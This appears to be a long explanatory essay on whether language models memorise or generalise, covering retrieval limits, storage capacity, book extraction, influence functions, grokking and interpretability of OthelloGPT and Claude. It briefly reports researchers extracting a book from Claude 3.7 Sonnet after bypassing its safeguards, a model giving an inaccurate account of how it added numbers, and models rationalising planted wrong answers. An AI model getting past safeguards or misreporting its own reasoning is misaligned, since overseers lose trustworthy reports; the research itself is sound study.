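Large web search systems mostly use fewer than 1,000 numbers per document, and the largest research models use about 4,096. The limit becomes serious when users want large, arbitrary sets of documents, but much less so when only the number of documents grows.

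This argument depends mostly on the required gap. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) shows that without it, 2k + 1 dimensions are enough for every set of k documents, regardless of the total number of documents. *ℝ²ᵏ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval* (Wang, Yin and colleagues) likewise finds that the requirement grows with the size of the sets, not the size of the library. Five dimensions would therefore be enough for all pairs among a million documents. But the gap that Bangachev and colleagues can guarantee in that case is about 4 × 10⁻²⁶, which would be lost to rounding errors in ordinary computer arithmetic. For the largest possible gap, the number of dimensions has to grow roughly in proportion to k × log(n/k), where n is the number of documents, and that rate of growth is also sufficient.

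### The LIMIT test

To test whether real systems run into trouble, Weller and colleagues built a test set called LIMIT. It contains 50,000 short documents, each listing things that one person likes, and 1,000 queries such as "who likes apples?". Each query has exactly two right answers, and the queries cover nearly every possible pair of the same 46 people.

The task is trivial for a person with a list, but *Retrieval Faces Hard Limits*, a news summary of the work, reports that the best of the leading embedding models placed only 19% of the right documents among its first 100 results. BM25, an old method that matches keywords, placed nearly 90%. But when the researchers replaced the liked things with synonyms in a smaller version of the test, BM25's score fell by more than 89%, compared with 39% for one of the embedding models.

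The smaller version contains only the 46 relevant documents. The best embedding model still found fewer than 60% of the right answers when it returned two results per query. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model from Google, received all 46 documents and all 1,000 queries in one prompt and answered every query correctly. A language model can relate the words of each query to the words of each document, and doesn't depend on a summary that another network made before the query was known.

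The embeddings' limited size is not the main cause here. When Weller and colleagues adjusted the lists of numbers directly to fit the answers, 12 dimensions were enough for the 46 documents, and the models have hundreds or thousands. In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard Even When Vector Retrieval Is Geometrically Easy*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) separated the two possible causes on 20 collections of documents. They left the document embeddings unchanged and used the known answers to calculate a good list of numbers for each query. These lists could retrieve at least 95% of the right documents on nearly all the collections, but the networks that turn queries into numbers rarely retrieved more than half.

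Fine-tuning did not close the gap. On LIMIT, a model with four billion parameters learned its training queries perfectly but found only 6.8% of the right documents for new queries, although all those documents had appeared in training. In this case the sceptics are right that the network memorised its examples and failed to find the rule. Wikum and colleagues caution that a different training setup might do better.

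A different comparison rule did solve it. Multi-vector models keep a separate embedding for each token, match each query token with the most similar token in the document, and add up the scores. After fine-tuning, one such model found 99.8% of the right documents for new queries. Its rule makes it easy to learn that a query about apples should match a document containing "apples". *UIBK-Embedding* (2026) reports that its model, which combines the single-vector and multi-vector methods, scored 91.4% on the small version of LIMIT, against 19.0% to 54.3% for single-vector models. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Garg and Shiragur, 2026) constructs problems for which single embeddings would have to be exponentially large, while multi-vector ones stay manageable. The sceptics are therefore right that the designer's choice of rule matters a great deal, but the rule contains no information about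 who likes apples.

A theoretical result from Wikum and colleagues also bears on Domingos's phrase about selecting features. They constructed a task that a small network could perform perfectly with the right parameters. But any method that learns only from averages over the training data, as gradient descent roughly does, would need exponentially many averages to do better than chance. The design allows the right network, but such training cannot feasibly find it, so selecting from a fixed space can be most of the difficulty of learning.

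### Telling a learner from a search index

New data change what a search index can return, and in a system that learns features they also change what it treats as similar. One can check for this by replacing everything in the store, for example by swapping the library's documents on tyres and bread for documents on unblocking a sink and sharpening a knife. A plain keyword index keeps nothing useful from the old collection. The network that produces the embeddings can still place "my drain is clogged" near the document on sinks, because it learned that similarity from other texts before the library existed. Embedding-based search is therefore an index built on a system that has learned, and the same is true of language models with an added nearest-neighbour memory.

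A system can learn in Mitchell's broad sense without learning which cases to treat as similar. The temperature line generalises with a fixed measure of similarity, and a network in the kernel regime can too. But when training changes that measure, and the change helps with cases outside the training data, "search" no longer explains the result, because the search relies on a standard of comparison that the system had to acquire.

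The improvement on new cases is essential. Wikum and colleagues fine-tuned the same four-billion-parameter model on BRIGHT, a set of questions that often share few words with their relevant documents. The model retrieved 98% of the right documents for the questions it had trained on and 25% for the others. Training had changed what the model treated as similar, but most of that change didn't help with questions outside the training set.

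## How much a model stores and whether its answers are looked up

A model can look up only what it has stored, so the sceptics' claim that its parameters hold the training cases in compressed form depends on how much the parameters can store. Researchers have measured this capacity.

### Measuring capacity with random data

Ordinary text is a poor guide to storage capacity, because a model that completes "17 + 25 =" may have stored the sum or worked it out. In *How much can language models memorize?* (first released in 2025 and presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026), John Morris and colleagues avoided this problem by training language models on sequences of randomly chosen tokens. No rule connects one random token to the next, so a model can beat chance only by storing information about the particular sequence.

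Suppose each sequence has 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. One choice among 2,048 takes 11 bits to write down, so the sequence takes 704. If the trained model's predictions reduce that to 100 bits, the model has stored the other 604. The total stored is the sum of these savings over all the sequences. As Morris and colleagues used more sequences, the total rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Computers typically keep each parameter as a 16-bit number, so less than a quarter of the space held data.

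Other methods give similar figures. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2025) trained models on artificial collections of facts in a form like "USA, capital, Washington D.C." and found that the models could store at most 2 bits per parameter. Rounding each parameter to 8 bits did not reduce this limit, but rounding to 4 bits cut it to 0.7. Allen-Zhu and Li estimated that a model with 7 billion parameters could hold more knowledge than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) puts the plausible range at 2 to 4 bits per parameter.

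*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) applied the random-data method to LoRA's small sets of added parameters. The highest capacity measured was 2 bits per parameter, a lower bound because training was short. Before training, one smaller model needed 1,068 bits to encode a random sequence containing 704 bits of information, because its predictions were fitted to ordinary language. After training, it needed about 840 bits for random sequences outside its training data. It had learned the overall statistics of random tokens, so even training on random data produced some general learning.

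### Fifteen trillion tokens and 3.6 gigabytes

Meta trained its smallest Llama 3 language model, which has 8 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens. A token is roughly 4 bytes of text.

| | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | 15 trillion × 4 bytes | 60 terabytes |
| Capacity of the parameters | 8 billion × 3.6 bits | 3.6 gigabytes |

The text is nearly 17,000 times larger than the capacity, but this comparison needs adjusting because text compresses well. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) reports that gzip, a common compression program, reduces a billion bytes of Wikipedia to 32.3% of their size, while Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, reduces them to 8.3%. *Test-Time Steering for Lossless Text Compression via Weighted Product of Experts* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 8-billion-parameter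 Llama 3 reduces the same text to 8.1%, competition mathematics to 6.9% and computer code to 5.6%.

At 8.1%, the 60 terabytes shrink to about 4.9, which is still 1,350 times the model's capacity. The 4.9 terabytes already exclude whatever the model has stored, because the compressed file contains only what the model failed to predict. Recovering the training text exactly would require both the model and several terabytes of corrections. Web text also contains many duplicates, but even if these made it ten times more compressible, the compressed text would still be 135 times the capacity.

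An 8-billion-parameter model therefore cannot hold a complete copy of its training data, however well compressed, but it could hold a large selection. A 100,000-word novel takes about 600,000 bytes, or 49,000 after compression, so the model's capacity of 3.6 gigabytes would fit more than 70,000 novels if it stored nothing else. A larger model could hold a larger share of its training data. Meta trained a 405-billion-parameter version on about as much text, and its capacity would be about 180 gigabytes, or one twenty-seventh of the compressed text.

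The calculation is also consistent with a model being what Ted Chiang calls a "blurry JPEG", a copy that drops most of the detail. But making such a copy requires a way to choose which details to keep, and a storage limit doesn't provide one.

A model can compress some data without having stored copies of it. Delétang and colleagues used Chinchilla, which was trained mainly on text, to compress patches of photographs to less than half their original size, while PNG, a format designed for images, reduced them to 58.5%. They attribute this to the model adapting to patterns in the data it has just processed. These figures exclude the size of the model, which at 140 gigabytes is far too large to be practical for compressing one gigabyte of photographs.

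### Memorising and generalising in the same network

A network with room to memorise its training data does not necessarily do so. The classic demonstration of this capacity is "Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization" (2017), in which Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained image networks on CIFAR-10 after replacing every label with a random one. As with the shuffled digit labels, the networks fitted their training data, here all 50,000 photographs, but did no better than chance on new ones. They also fitted images of pure noise. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, a network reached 95% training accuracy with random labels.

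With true labels, the same designs classified most new photographs correctly. For these networks, the experiment refuted the explanation many researchers then gave for generalisation, that a network was too small or too constrained to memorise its data. It did not show that these networks memorise when a rule is available. Devansh Arpit and colleagues found later in 2017 that networks trained on real data tend to learn simple patterns first, and that some standard training techniques hinder memorising noise but do little harm to performance on real data.

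Studies disagree about whether language models memorise or generalise first. Morris and colleagues trained models on increasingly large collections of text, and report that the models memorise until their capacity is full and only then begin to generalise. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, found the opposite order in very small models trained on an artificial language. The language had 60 words in six classes of ten, and every sentence followed one of two patterns, such as one word from each class in a fixed order.

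In this language, a six-word sentence takes 35.4 bits if any word can occur anywhere. Knowing the grammar alone reduces this to 20.9 bits, because only 2 million sentences are grammatical. A model that needs fewer than 20.9 bits for its training sentences must have stored something about those particular sentences. Early in training, the number of bits the models needed fell towards 20.9 for both training sentences and new ones. Much later, the larger models fell below 20.9 bits on the training sentences and got worse on new ones, while the smallest model stayed near 20.9 on both.

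The two results may be compatible, because Morris and colleagues varied the amount of data, while Wang and colleagues tracked changes during training. A model with too little data for its size may learn the rule first and memorise the examples afterwards. Large language models typically train on far more text than they can store and go through it only a few times, so they should be less prone to this kind of memorising, except with text that recurs often.

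### Whole books

Some text recurs often, and models can store it word for word. In "Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models" (2025), A. Feder Cooper and colleagues took 100-token passages from published books, gave a model the first 50 tokens of each, and calculated the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50. They focused particularly on passages with a probability of at least one half, which requires an average of about 98.6% per token.

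For Llama 3.1 70B, passages that passed this test covered 42% of the first Harry Potter book, compared with 4.4% for a similarly large model from the first Llama generation. Llama 3.1 70B's figure for *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel by Richard Kadrey, was 0.13%. Cooper and colleagues concluded that most models do not memorise most books, but that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few almost entirely. It could generate nearly all of the Harry Potter book from the opening words alone.

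A follow-up, "Extracting Books from Production Language Models" (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), tested commercial systems. It recovered 95.8% of a book almost verbatim from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after bypassing the model's safeguards. For the first Harry Potter book, the figures were 76.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% for Grok 3 and 4.0% for GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1's figure is low partly because the model refused to continue, so it does not measure how much of the book the model had stored.

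All of this is consistent with the capacity calculation, since a compressed copy of the first Harry Potter book would take up only about a millionth of the capacity of a 70-billion-parameter model. Famous books are also quoted and copied many times on the web, and each repetition makes the model more likely to memorise the wording. Shakespeare's works may be another example. In the compression results, Zhang and colleagues measured 14.0% on them for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and 4.7% for the 8-billion one, although the two differed by less than a percentage point on Wikipedia. The most likely reason is that the larger model had memorised much of Shakespeare, though Meta also trained the two models differently.

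A model that reproduces a training passage has not necessarily stored it. For example, a model could correctly complete the training sentence "The murder was committed by John Doe" simply because John Doe is a common placeholder name. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh, 2026) therefore compares the probability of an ending after its original beginning with its average probability after 5,000 randomly chosen beginnings. The ending counts as memorised only if the ratio of the first probability to the second is high.

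By this standard, between 55% and 90% of the sequences that the usual test labels as memorised were common text. The share was highest when the ending was a name, and it was about 40% even among sequences known to occur only once in the training data. These figures depend on the threshold chosen for the ratio. Tiwari and colleagues could check their measure against retraining for only 50 short examples, where the two agreed fairly well. The result also doesn't explain how models reproduce pages of Harry Potter, which nobody could guess from common phrases. Models do store some text word for word, but studies that count every exact match overstate how much.

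### How far pure look-up can go

Another way to test the sceptical view is to build a system that only looks things up and compare it with a language model. A table of whole prompts would not work because almost all long prompts are new. In "Infini-gram" (2024), Jiacheng Liu and colleagues avoided this problem with an index that finds the longest available match.

Suppose a text ends with "she posted the parcel to her aunt in". If these words do not occur together in the indexed text, the program drops words from the front until the rest matches, perhaps at "to her aunt in". If that phrase occurs 12 times and "London" follows it 5 times, the program gives "London" a probability of 5/12. The program sets no upper limit on the length of the match, whereas older n-gram models fix it in advance, usually at five words or fewer. The index covers 5 trillion tokens.

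The program correctly predicted the next token 47% of the time in text written by people, and more than 75% of the time when the match was at least 16 tokens long. This is impressive for a method with no training and supports the sceptics' point that people underestimate how much of what they write already exists somewhere. Combining the index with a language model also improved the model's predictions, so the model had not absorbed everything the index could supply. But the index needs about 7 bytes per token, or 35 terabytes in total, while an 8-billion-parameter model needs 16 gigabytes. A short match may also leave out the part of the text that matters. In a sum with unusual numbers, the longest match might be only "the answer is", without the numbers needed to work it out.

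In "Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics" (2024), Timothy Nguyen tested how often simple rules could reproduce a trained model's predictions. The rules were based on counts of what follows the last few tokens in the training data, in some cases ignoring one or more of those tokens. For each prediction, Nguyen selected the rule that best matched the model's output. That rule had the same top choice as the model for 79% of predictions on simple children's stories and 68% on Wikipedia. Because he used the model's output to select the rule, these high figures show that a suitable rule often exists, not that anyone could have known in advance which one to use. The models were also small by current standards, and the hardest predictions are probably among the remaining 21% or 32%.

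A third kind of system adds look-up to a trained model. In "Generalization through Memorization" (2020), Urvashi Khandelwal and colleagues saved each token in the training data with an embedding of the text before it. When the model predicts a token, the system finds the saved embeddings most similar to that of the current text and mixes their tokens into the prediction. On Wikipedia articles, this reduced perplexity from 18.65 to 15.79. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between.

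If reasoning were mostly finding similar cases, such a memory should improve it too. Shangyi Geng, Wenting Zhao and Alexander Rush tested this in "Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning" (2024). The memory helped with tasks where recognising similar inputs is enough, such as judging whether a review is positive. It did not help with questions that require combining several facts, which the system often got wrong even when it retrieved the right material. This is good evidence that nearest-neighbour look-up is not enough for such questions. It is weaker evidence about ordinary models, because they might blend stored material better than this system does.

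*Prototype Language Models* (Ley, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives the sceptics more support. It describes models that make each prediction mainly by mixing a small number of learned "prototypes", each of which stays close to a group of similar passages in the training data. With up to 1.6 billion parameters, these models scored at most 2.5 percentage points below ordinary ones on average. So a model can work well when its last step resembles matching against known cases. However, all the earlier layers are those of an ordinary network, and they determine which passages count as similar. The design also keeps a separate channel for whatever the prototypes fail to capture.

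### Influence functions

The direct way to trace an answer to a training document is to delete the document, train the model again and see whether the answer changes. Nobody can do this for millions of documents, so researchers estimate the result with influence functions, a method from statistics:

influence of a document = −∇f · H⁻¹∇L

Here L is the loss on the document and f is the quantity of interest, for example the logarithm of the probability the model gives its answer. As before, ∇ is the gradient. H, the Hessian, is a table of how sharply the average training loss curves in every direction. Training on the document pushes the parameters along −∇L. Multiplying by H⁻¹ weakens the push in directions where the loss on the other documents would rise steeply, and strengthens it in directions where that loss would barely change. The dot product of the result with ∇f gives the effect on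 the answer.

For example, a model might have a single parameter, its estimate of the rent for any flat, and be trained on four flats with rents of €800, €900, €1,000 and €1,300. If the loss is half the squared error, training sets the estimate to the average, €1,000. For the €1,300 flat, the slope of the loss is −300 and the curvature is 1, so the flat's influence on the estimate is +300. Since the flat is a quarter of the data, the method predicts that removing it would lower the estimate by €75. The actual fall is €100, because the other three rents average €900. The prediction is roughly right, and with thousands of flats the error would be negligible.

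For a model with 7 billion parameters, H would have 49 quintillion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. A more basic problem, as Ley and colleagues point out, is that the method assumes a loss with a single lowest point that training has reached, which is not true of language models. The estimates can disagree with actual retraining and vary with the network's depth or the order of the data. They may also reflect random differences between training runs rather than the effect of a document. Redundancy is also a problem because if 100 pages name the highest mountain, removing any one of them changes nothing, even though the answer depends on the group.

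### Facts and procedures

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used influence functions to compare how language models answer factual and reasoning questions. They studied two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on each answer. The documents had 512 tokens each, or about 2.5 billion in total. Each model received 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions asked both models to find the slope of a line through two points. They also asked the smaller model to do two-step arithmetic, such as (7 − 4) × 7, and the larger one to solve linear equations. Ruis and colleagues chose types of problem that the models solved at least 80% of the time.

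For each question, they then searched the 500 most influential documents (the top 0.01%) for the answer. For reasoning questions, they also counted cases where the steps appeared in separate documents, such as 7 − 4 = 3 in one and 3 × 7 = 21 in another.

| Questions whose answer appeared in the top 500 documents | 7 billion parameters | 35 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 55% | 30% |
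| Reasoning | 7.4% | 0% |

Missing documents do not fully explain the difference. For 13 of the 20 two-step sums, a further search found documents that contained the answer to a step but were not among the most influential. The larger model's figure for facts is probably lower because it was asked harder questions, such as what year the Beinecke Library opened.

The documents that influenced the reasoning answers often showed how to solve the problem. For the slope questions, the 100 most influential documents included some with the formula or a program for calculating slopes for 16 of 20 questions in the smaller model and all 20 in the larger one. A document that raised the probability of one reasoning answer also tended to raise that of others of the same type, such as slope answers with different numbers, whereas most factual questions depended on separate sets of documents. This correlation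 mostly disappeared for control questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning, so shared wording does not explain most of it. Individual documents also had less influence on reasoning answers than on factual ones, relative to the amount of information in the answer.

These results are consistent with the models recalling facts from particular texts but using a general method for slopes and sums. A method learned from many sources should spread influence more widely, but in the larger model, a few top documents accounted for a greater share of the total influence for reasoning questions than for factual ones. Ruis and colleagues suggest this may be because a model needs many repetitions to memorise a fact, but they say the finding could also be noise.

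The main weakness is that 2.5 billion tokens are a small part of the training data, so the models could have relied on rare documents that the sample missed. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely for subtraction and multiplication of small numbers, since the documents they found were plainly relevant. They also ignored the later training that taught the models to follow instructions, and they calculated influence through only some of the parameters in each layer. They checked that the scores were meaningful using a 7-billion-parameter model that they had fine-tuned. Removing the most influential fine-tuning documents and training it again lowered its accuracy more than removing the same number at random.

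The study by Ruis and colleagues is strong evidence against stored answers to these problems, but almost no evidence against stored procedures. The models could have looked up the method instead of the answer, which Chollet's comparison of a language model to a database of programs allows for. Even then, the model would have to put the numbers into a slope formula and do the arithmetic to get the slope of a particular line, so "retrieval" does not describe the whole process. The study also covers only simple mathematics, and Ruis and colleagues accept that models retrieve in other cases, for example when test questions have appeared often in the training data.

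### Grammar from indirect evidence

Retraining is practical with small models, and Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used it in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* to check influence scores for grammar. They trained models with 67 million parameters on 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia and tested them on 15 points of English grammar. Each test pairs a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one, and the model passes if it gives the grammatical one a higher probability. For example, "Most adults who left Victoria noticed" should continue with "themselves", not "herself", because the word refers back to the adults.

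For each point, they ranked the training sentences by influence and set aside direct evidence, meaning sentences that contained the construction itself. From the rest they took the 60,000 most influential, about 2.5% of the total. One of these was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", which has the same kind of agreement but no intervening "who" clause. They then trained new models without the 60,000 sentences.

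The new models did worse on all 15 points than models that had lost 60,000 random sentences of similar length and vocabulary. Their accuracy was 3 to 44 percentage points lower, with a median of about 12. Removing the sentences that shared the most words with the test did less damage, so overlapping vocabulary cannot explain the drop. The influential sentences were typically 4.7 times as likely as random ones to share part of the construction's structure. Removing the influential sentences for one point lowered accuracy on that point by a median of 11.4 percentage points, but by only 0.3 on any other.

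This is better evidence than influence scores alone, because the effect showed up in models trained without the sentences. A model's judgement about one construction can depend on thousands of sentences with a different but related construction, which is hard to describe as looking up a stored case. The effect follows grammatical structure more than shared words, though a sceptic could still call it blending. However, the largest losses were mostly on points that the models had barely learned, and the automatic filters may have let some direct evidence through. Dai and colleagues also needed 270 training runs for models about a hundred times smaller than the smaller one in Ruis's study.

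### Whether reasoning models derive or recall

A reasoning model's answer may come from memory even when the model has written out its steps. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reasoning or Retrieval?* by interfering separately with reasoning and memory. They used multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly. To interfere with reasoning, they added a misleading remark to the model's written steps, such as a claim that a reliable expert favoured answer B. To interfere with memory, they fine-tuned the model to associate the question with a particular wrong answer.

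Either change could make a model switch to a wrong answer, and the two were more effective together when they pointed to the same wrong answer. When they pointed to different answers, the model sometimes followed one and sometimes the other. The planted memories had less effect in mathematics and logic than in other subjects, and less effect on larger models. They also had less effect on models trained by trial and error with rewards than on models trained to imitate another model's written solutions. The models trained by imitation more often wrote a plausible argument for the planted answer, justifying a conclusion that had come from memory.

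These experiments show that both routes exist, but not how often models use memory in normal operation, because the researchers planted the memories themselves. In mathematics, models resisted both misleading remarks and planted memories, which might mean that they calculated the answer or that they had stored the original answer more firmly. Wang and colleagues also tried making models forget memorised answers during reward training. Accuracy rose by up to 22.8% on problems like those in training and by up to 5.8% on others, which suggests that memorised answers had been hindering models from learning to solve the problems.

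Another test, which takes fewer resources, changes the prompt instead of the model. If a model has memorised a text, a tiny change to the prompt should make its performance drop sharply, while a model that has learned the underlying pattern should get worse only gradually. Djiré, Barr and colleagues applied this idea in *Learned or Memorized?* (2026) to eight language models for computer code and 19 collections of test problems. Their score is the largest drop in performance between consecutive levels of alteration.

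The scores varied widely with the model and the task. StarCoder reached 0.8 on APPS, a set of programming problems that its developers had included in its training data, while QwenCoder stayed below 0.4 on most sets. Summarising code gave scores below 0.3, and writing tests for code gave 0.4 to 0.7. Scores were low on Defects4J and CVEFixes, two collections that many researchers suspected models had memorised. A high score could also come from a model that has only half learned a skill and so fails when the wording changes. A low score is more informative, because a model that depended on the exact text of a problem should do worse when that text is slightly wrong.

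## What trained networks compute internally

Tracing language models' answers back to training documents suggests that the models have general methods for simple sums, but it can't show what those methods are. To find out, researchers examine a network's activations, the numbers its units (neurons) produce while it processes an input. They often train a small separate program, called a probe, to detect some property from the activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it, so researchers also change or remove activations and check whether the output changes as expected.

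### A network that adds by turning a circle

The most complete analysis concerns addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours. Any total of 113 or more wraps round, so 100 + 50 gives 37. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, had trained small networks to fill the gaps in tables of such operations. They represented each number as an arbitrary symbol, so the input did not indicate that 7 is closer to 8 than to 90. In one experiment, they trained a network on half of a division table. It got nearly all the training examples right within 1,000 steps, but took almost a million steps to do as well on the rest. They called this late generalisation "grokking".

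Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how one of these networks added numbers. They trained a one-layer Transformer on a random 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible pairs. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) uses the same split, with about 3,830 pairs for training and 8,939 for testing. Nanda and colleagues' network soon fitted the training pairs but still failed on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%.

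A look-up table of the training sums could not do this, because it has no entry for an unseen pair, and a random guess is right less than 1% of the time. If the table treated a + b and b + a as the same sum, it could answer roughly 30% of the unseen pairs. Blending the answers to nearby sums does better in principle, since the right answer to 100 + 50 lies halfway between the answers to 100 + 49 and 100 + 51. But that requires the order of the numbers, which the network had to derive from the training sums.

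The network's method treats each number as an angle on a circle. Adding two numbers means adding their angles, and going past a full turn subtracts 113 automatically. In steps:

1. Replace a with cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b with cos(wb) and sin(wb). Here w = 2πk/113, and the whole number k, the frequency, sets how far round the circle each step of 1 goes.
2. Combine them with the identities cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
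3. For every possible answer c from 0 to 112, use a similar identity to compute cos(w(a + b − c)). This equals 1 for the right answer and less for all others.
4. Add up the results for several frequencies and choose the c with the highest total.

The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A single frequency would barely separate the right answer, which would score 1, from the best wrong answer, which would score 0.998. With five equally weighted frequencies, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6.

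Nanda and colleagues tested this account by replacing and removing parts of the network. For 433 of the 512 neurons in its middle layer, a formula with a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variation in activation. Replacing those neurons' activations with the formulas' values did not affect accuracy. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output made the loss much worse, while removing everything else cut the loss by 70%. When they blocked the sines and cosines of all five frequencies, the network did worse than if it had given every answer the same probability.

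They also tracked how the method developed during training. For the first 1,400 passes the network only memorised, and removing the five frequencies did not affect its progress on the training sums. Over the next 8,000 passes it relied on them more and more, although its results on unseen sums hardly changed. Those results improved suddenly only afterwards, as the memorised material disappeared. The likely cause is weight decay, the steady shrinking of weights that Hinton also used in the family-tree network, because the circular method works with smaller weights than memorisation does. Without weight decay or something similar, the networks did not generalise on this task.

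A designer therefore supplied a necessary condition, weight decay, but it contains no information about circles or trigonometry. The training examples did not identify the task as addition either. Power and colleagues point out that multiplying non-zero numbers modulo a prime produces the same table as adding modulo one less than that prime, apart from the names of the symbols. The same type of network can also fail to find a rule. Power and colleagues' networks only memorised the training examples for x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, even when trained on 95% of the table.

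The addition network contains a look-up table of the sines and cosines for each number. The table has 113 rows, one per number, rather than the 12,769 needed to list every pair, and none of the rows contains a sum. Only the first of the method's four steps is retrieval.

### A board inside a network trained on moves

The addition task is unusual in having one neat solution, and the board game Othello is messier. Players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, and a move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour, so a list of moves does not directly show which player holds each square.

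Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a Transformer with 25 million parameters on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, and the training data contained neither the rules nor a picture of the board. The network's top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. The researchers then trained a second version without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. Its top prediction was still illegal only 0.02% of the time, so it was not recalling whole games.

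A probe could read the board from the network's activations with errors on as few as 1.7% of squares, compared with about 25% for an untrained network. Li and colleagues then altered the activations until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour. If the network used this internal board, its predicted moves should have changed to match the altered position, and they did. Measured against the altered position, the new predictions contained 0.12 errors on average, whereas the original predictions would have contained 2.68. The method worked equally well for positions that no legal game can reach. This is very hard to explain as retrieval, because no training game could show which moves follow an impossible position.

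The first probes had to be fairly complex, since simple linear ones got more than 20% of squares wrong. A follow-up, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), solved the problem, as described in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* by Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025). Linear probes were more than 99% accurate when trained to identify pieces as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. The network represented the board from the point of view of the player about to move, so researchers who looked only for the human categories could easily have missed this representation. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on Othello and report that all of them learned the board's layout, with very similar features.

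### Many local rules instead of one algorithm

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues, 2024) found that the network seems to work out the board by applying many independent rules, each covering a small part of it. One rule is roughly "if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent". This is sometimes wrong, and later layers correct it. Other neurons detect patterns that make a particular move legal. The game has 1,036 such patterns, and single neurons in three of the eight layers detect about three quarters of them almost perfectly.

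Singh and colleagues automated the search for such rules. In one layer, short rules about the board accounted for most of the variation in 913 of 2,048 neurons. The researchers then switched off the neurons that respond to one pattern, such as a particular diagonal, and measured how often the probability of the matching move fell below 1% of its original value. Outside the centre of the board, this happened in 7.7% of cases where the move was legal because of that pattern, compared with 0.8% where it was legal because of another pattern. The neurons do what their rules describe, but the network usually has other ways of reaching the same prediction.

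The 1,036 patterns are in a sense a look-up table, but its entries are arrangements of discs rather than stretches of past games, and the network has to compute the position before it can use them. A collection of local rules may also still implement an algorithm. A commenter on the post by Lin and colleagues pointed out that a standard circuit for fast addition also looks like a mass of unrelated local checks, because it performs them all at once. The Othello network has only eight layers for games of up to 60 moves, so it can't replay the game move by move. Lin and colleagues say they cannot rule out a single compact algorithm alongside the rules.

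The training data also matters. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, cite earlier work on a version trained on real championship games. That version could accept a move after one sequence and reject it after another that led to the same board, and it mostly produced illegal games once a small fraction of its moves were replaced with other legal ones. The version they studied themselves, trained on random games, gave illegal moves a low total probability, though this rose to 7.1% near the end of a game. Linear probes could distinguish legal from illegal moves and identify which rule a move broke. A simpler signal, based on how far the activations shift from one move to the next, ranked an illegal move above a legal one 68% of the time, or about 75% after further processing. Cao and colleagues have not yet tested whether the network's behaviour depends on any of these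 signals.

### Sums, capitals and rhymes in language models

Large language models also seem to do arithmetic piecemeal. Nikankin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, concluded that several such models use neither a robust algorithm nor memorised sums. Individual neurons respond to simple patterns, such as a result within a certain range, and raise the probability of the matching answers. One neuron they describe raises the probability of results between 4 and 6. No such neuron can solve a sum alone, but the weak effects of many can combine to single out the right number.

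In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku arrived at particular answers. They built a substitute for parts of the model from features that are easier to interpret, traced how these features influenced each other, and tested the result by changing features in the original model. For 36 + 59, one pathway estimated the size of the total while another computed its last digit, 5, from the final 6 and 9. Together they gave 95. The researchers describe the features for pairs of last digits as a look-up table, much like the addition facts that children memorise. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of carrying the one, so its account was not a reliable guide to the process.

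In the same study, researchers asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model activated features for Texas and then answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". The model was therefore using the intermediate step, though the researchers also found a direct connection from Dallas to Austin working alongside it. In a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" were active before the model began the second line. Suppressing them made the line end in "habit" instead. The model had selected a rhyme word before writing the line, even though it produces only one token at a time.

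These cases combine recall with calculation. The model has presumably memorised that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is its capital, but linking them is a separate step that works just as well when someone swaps in another state. The examples show that such steps occur, but not how often.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

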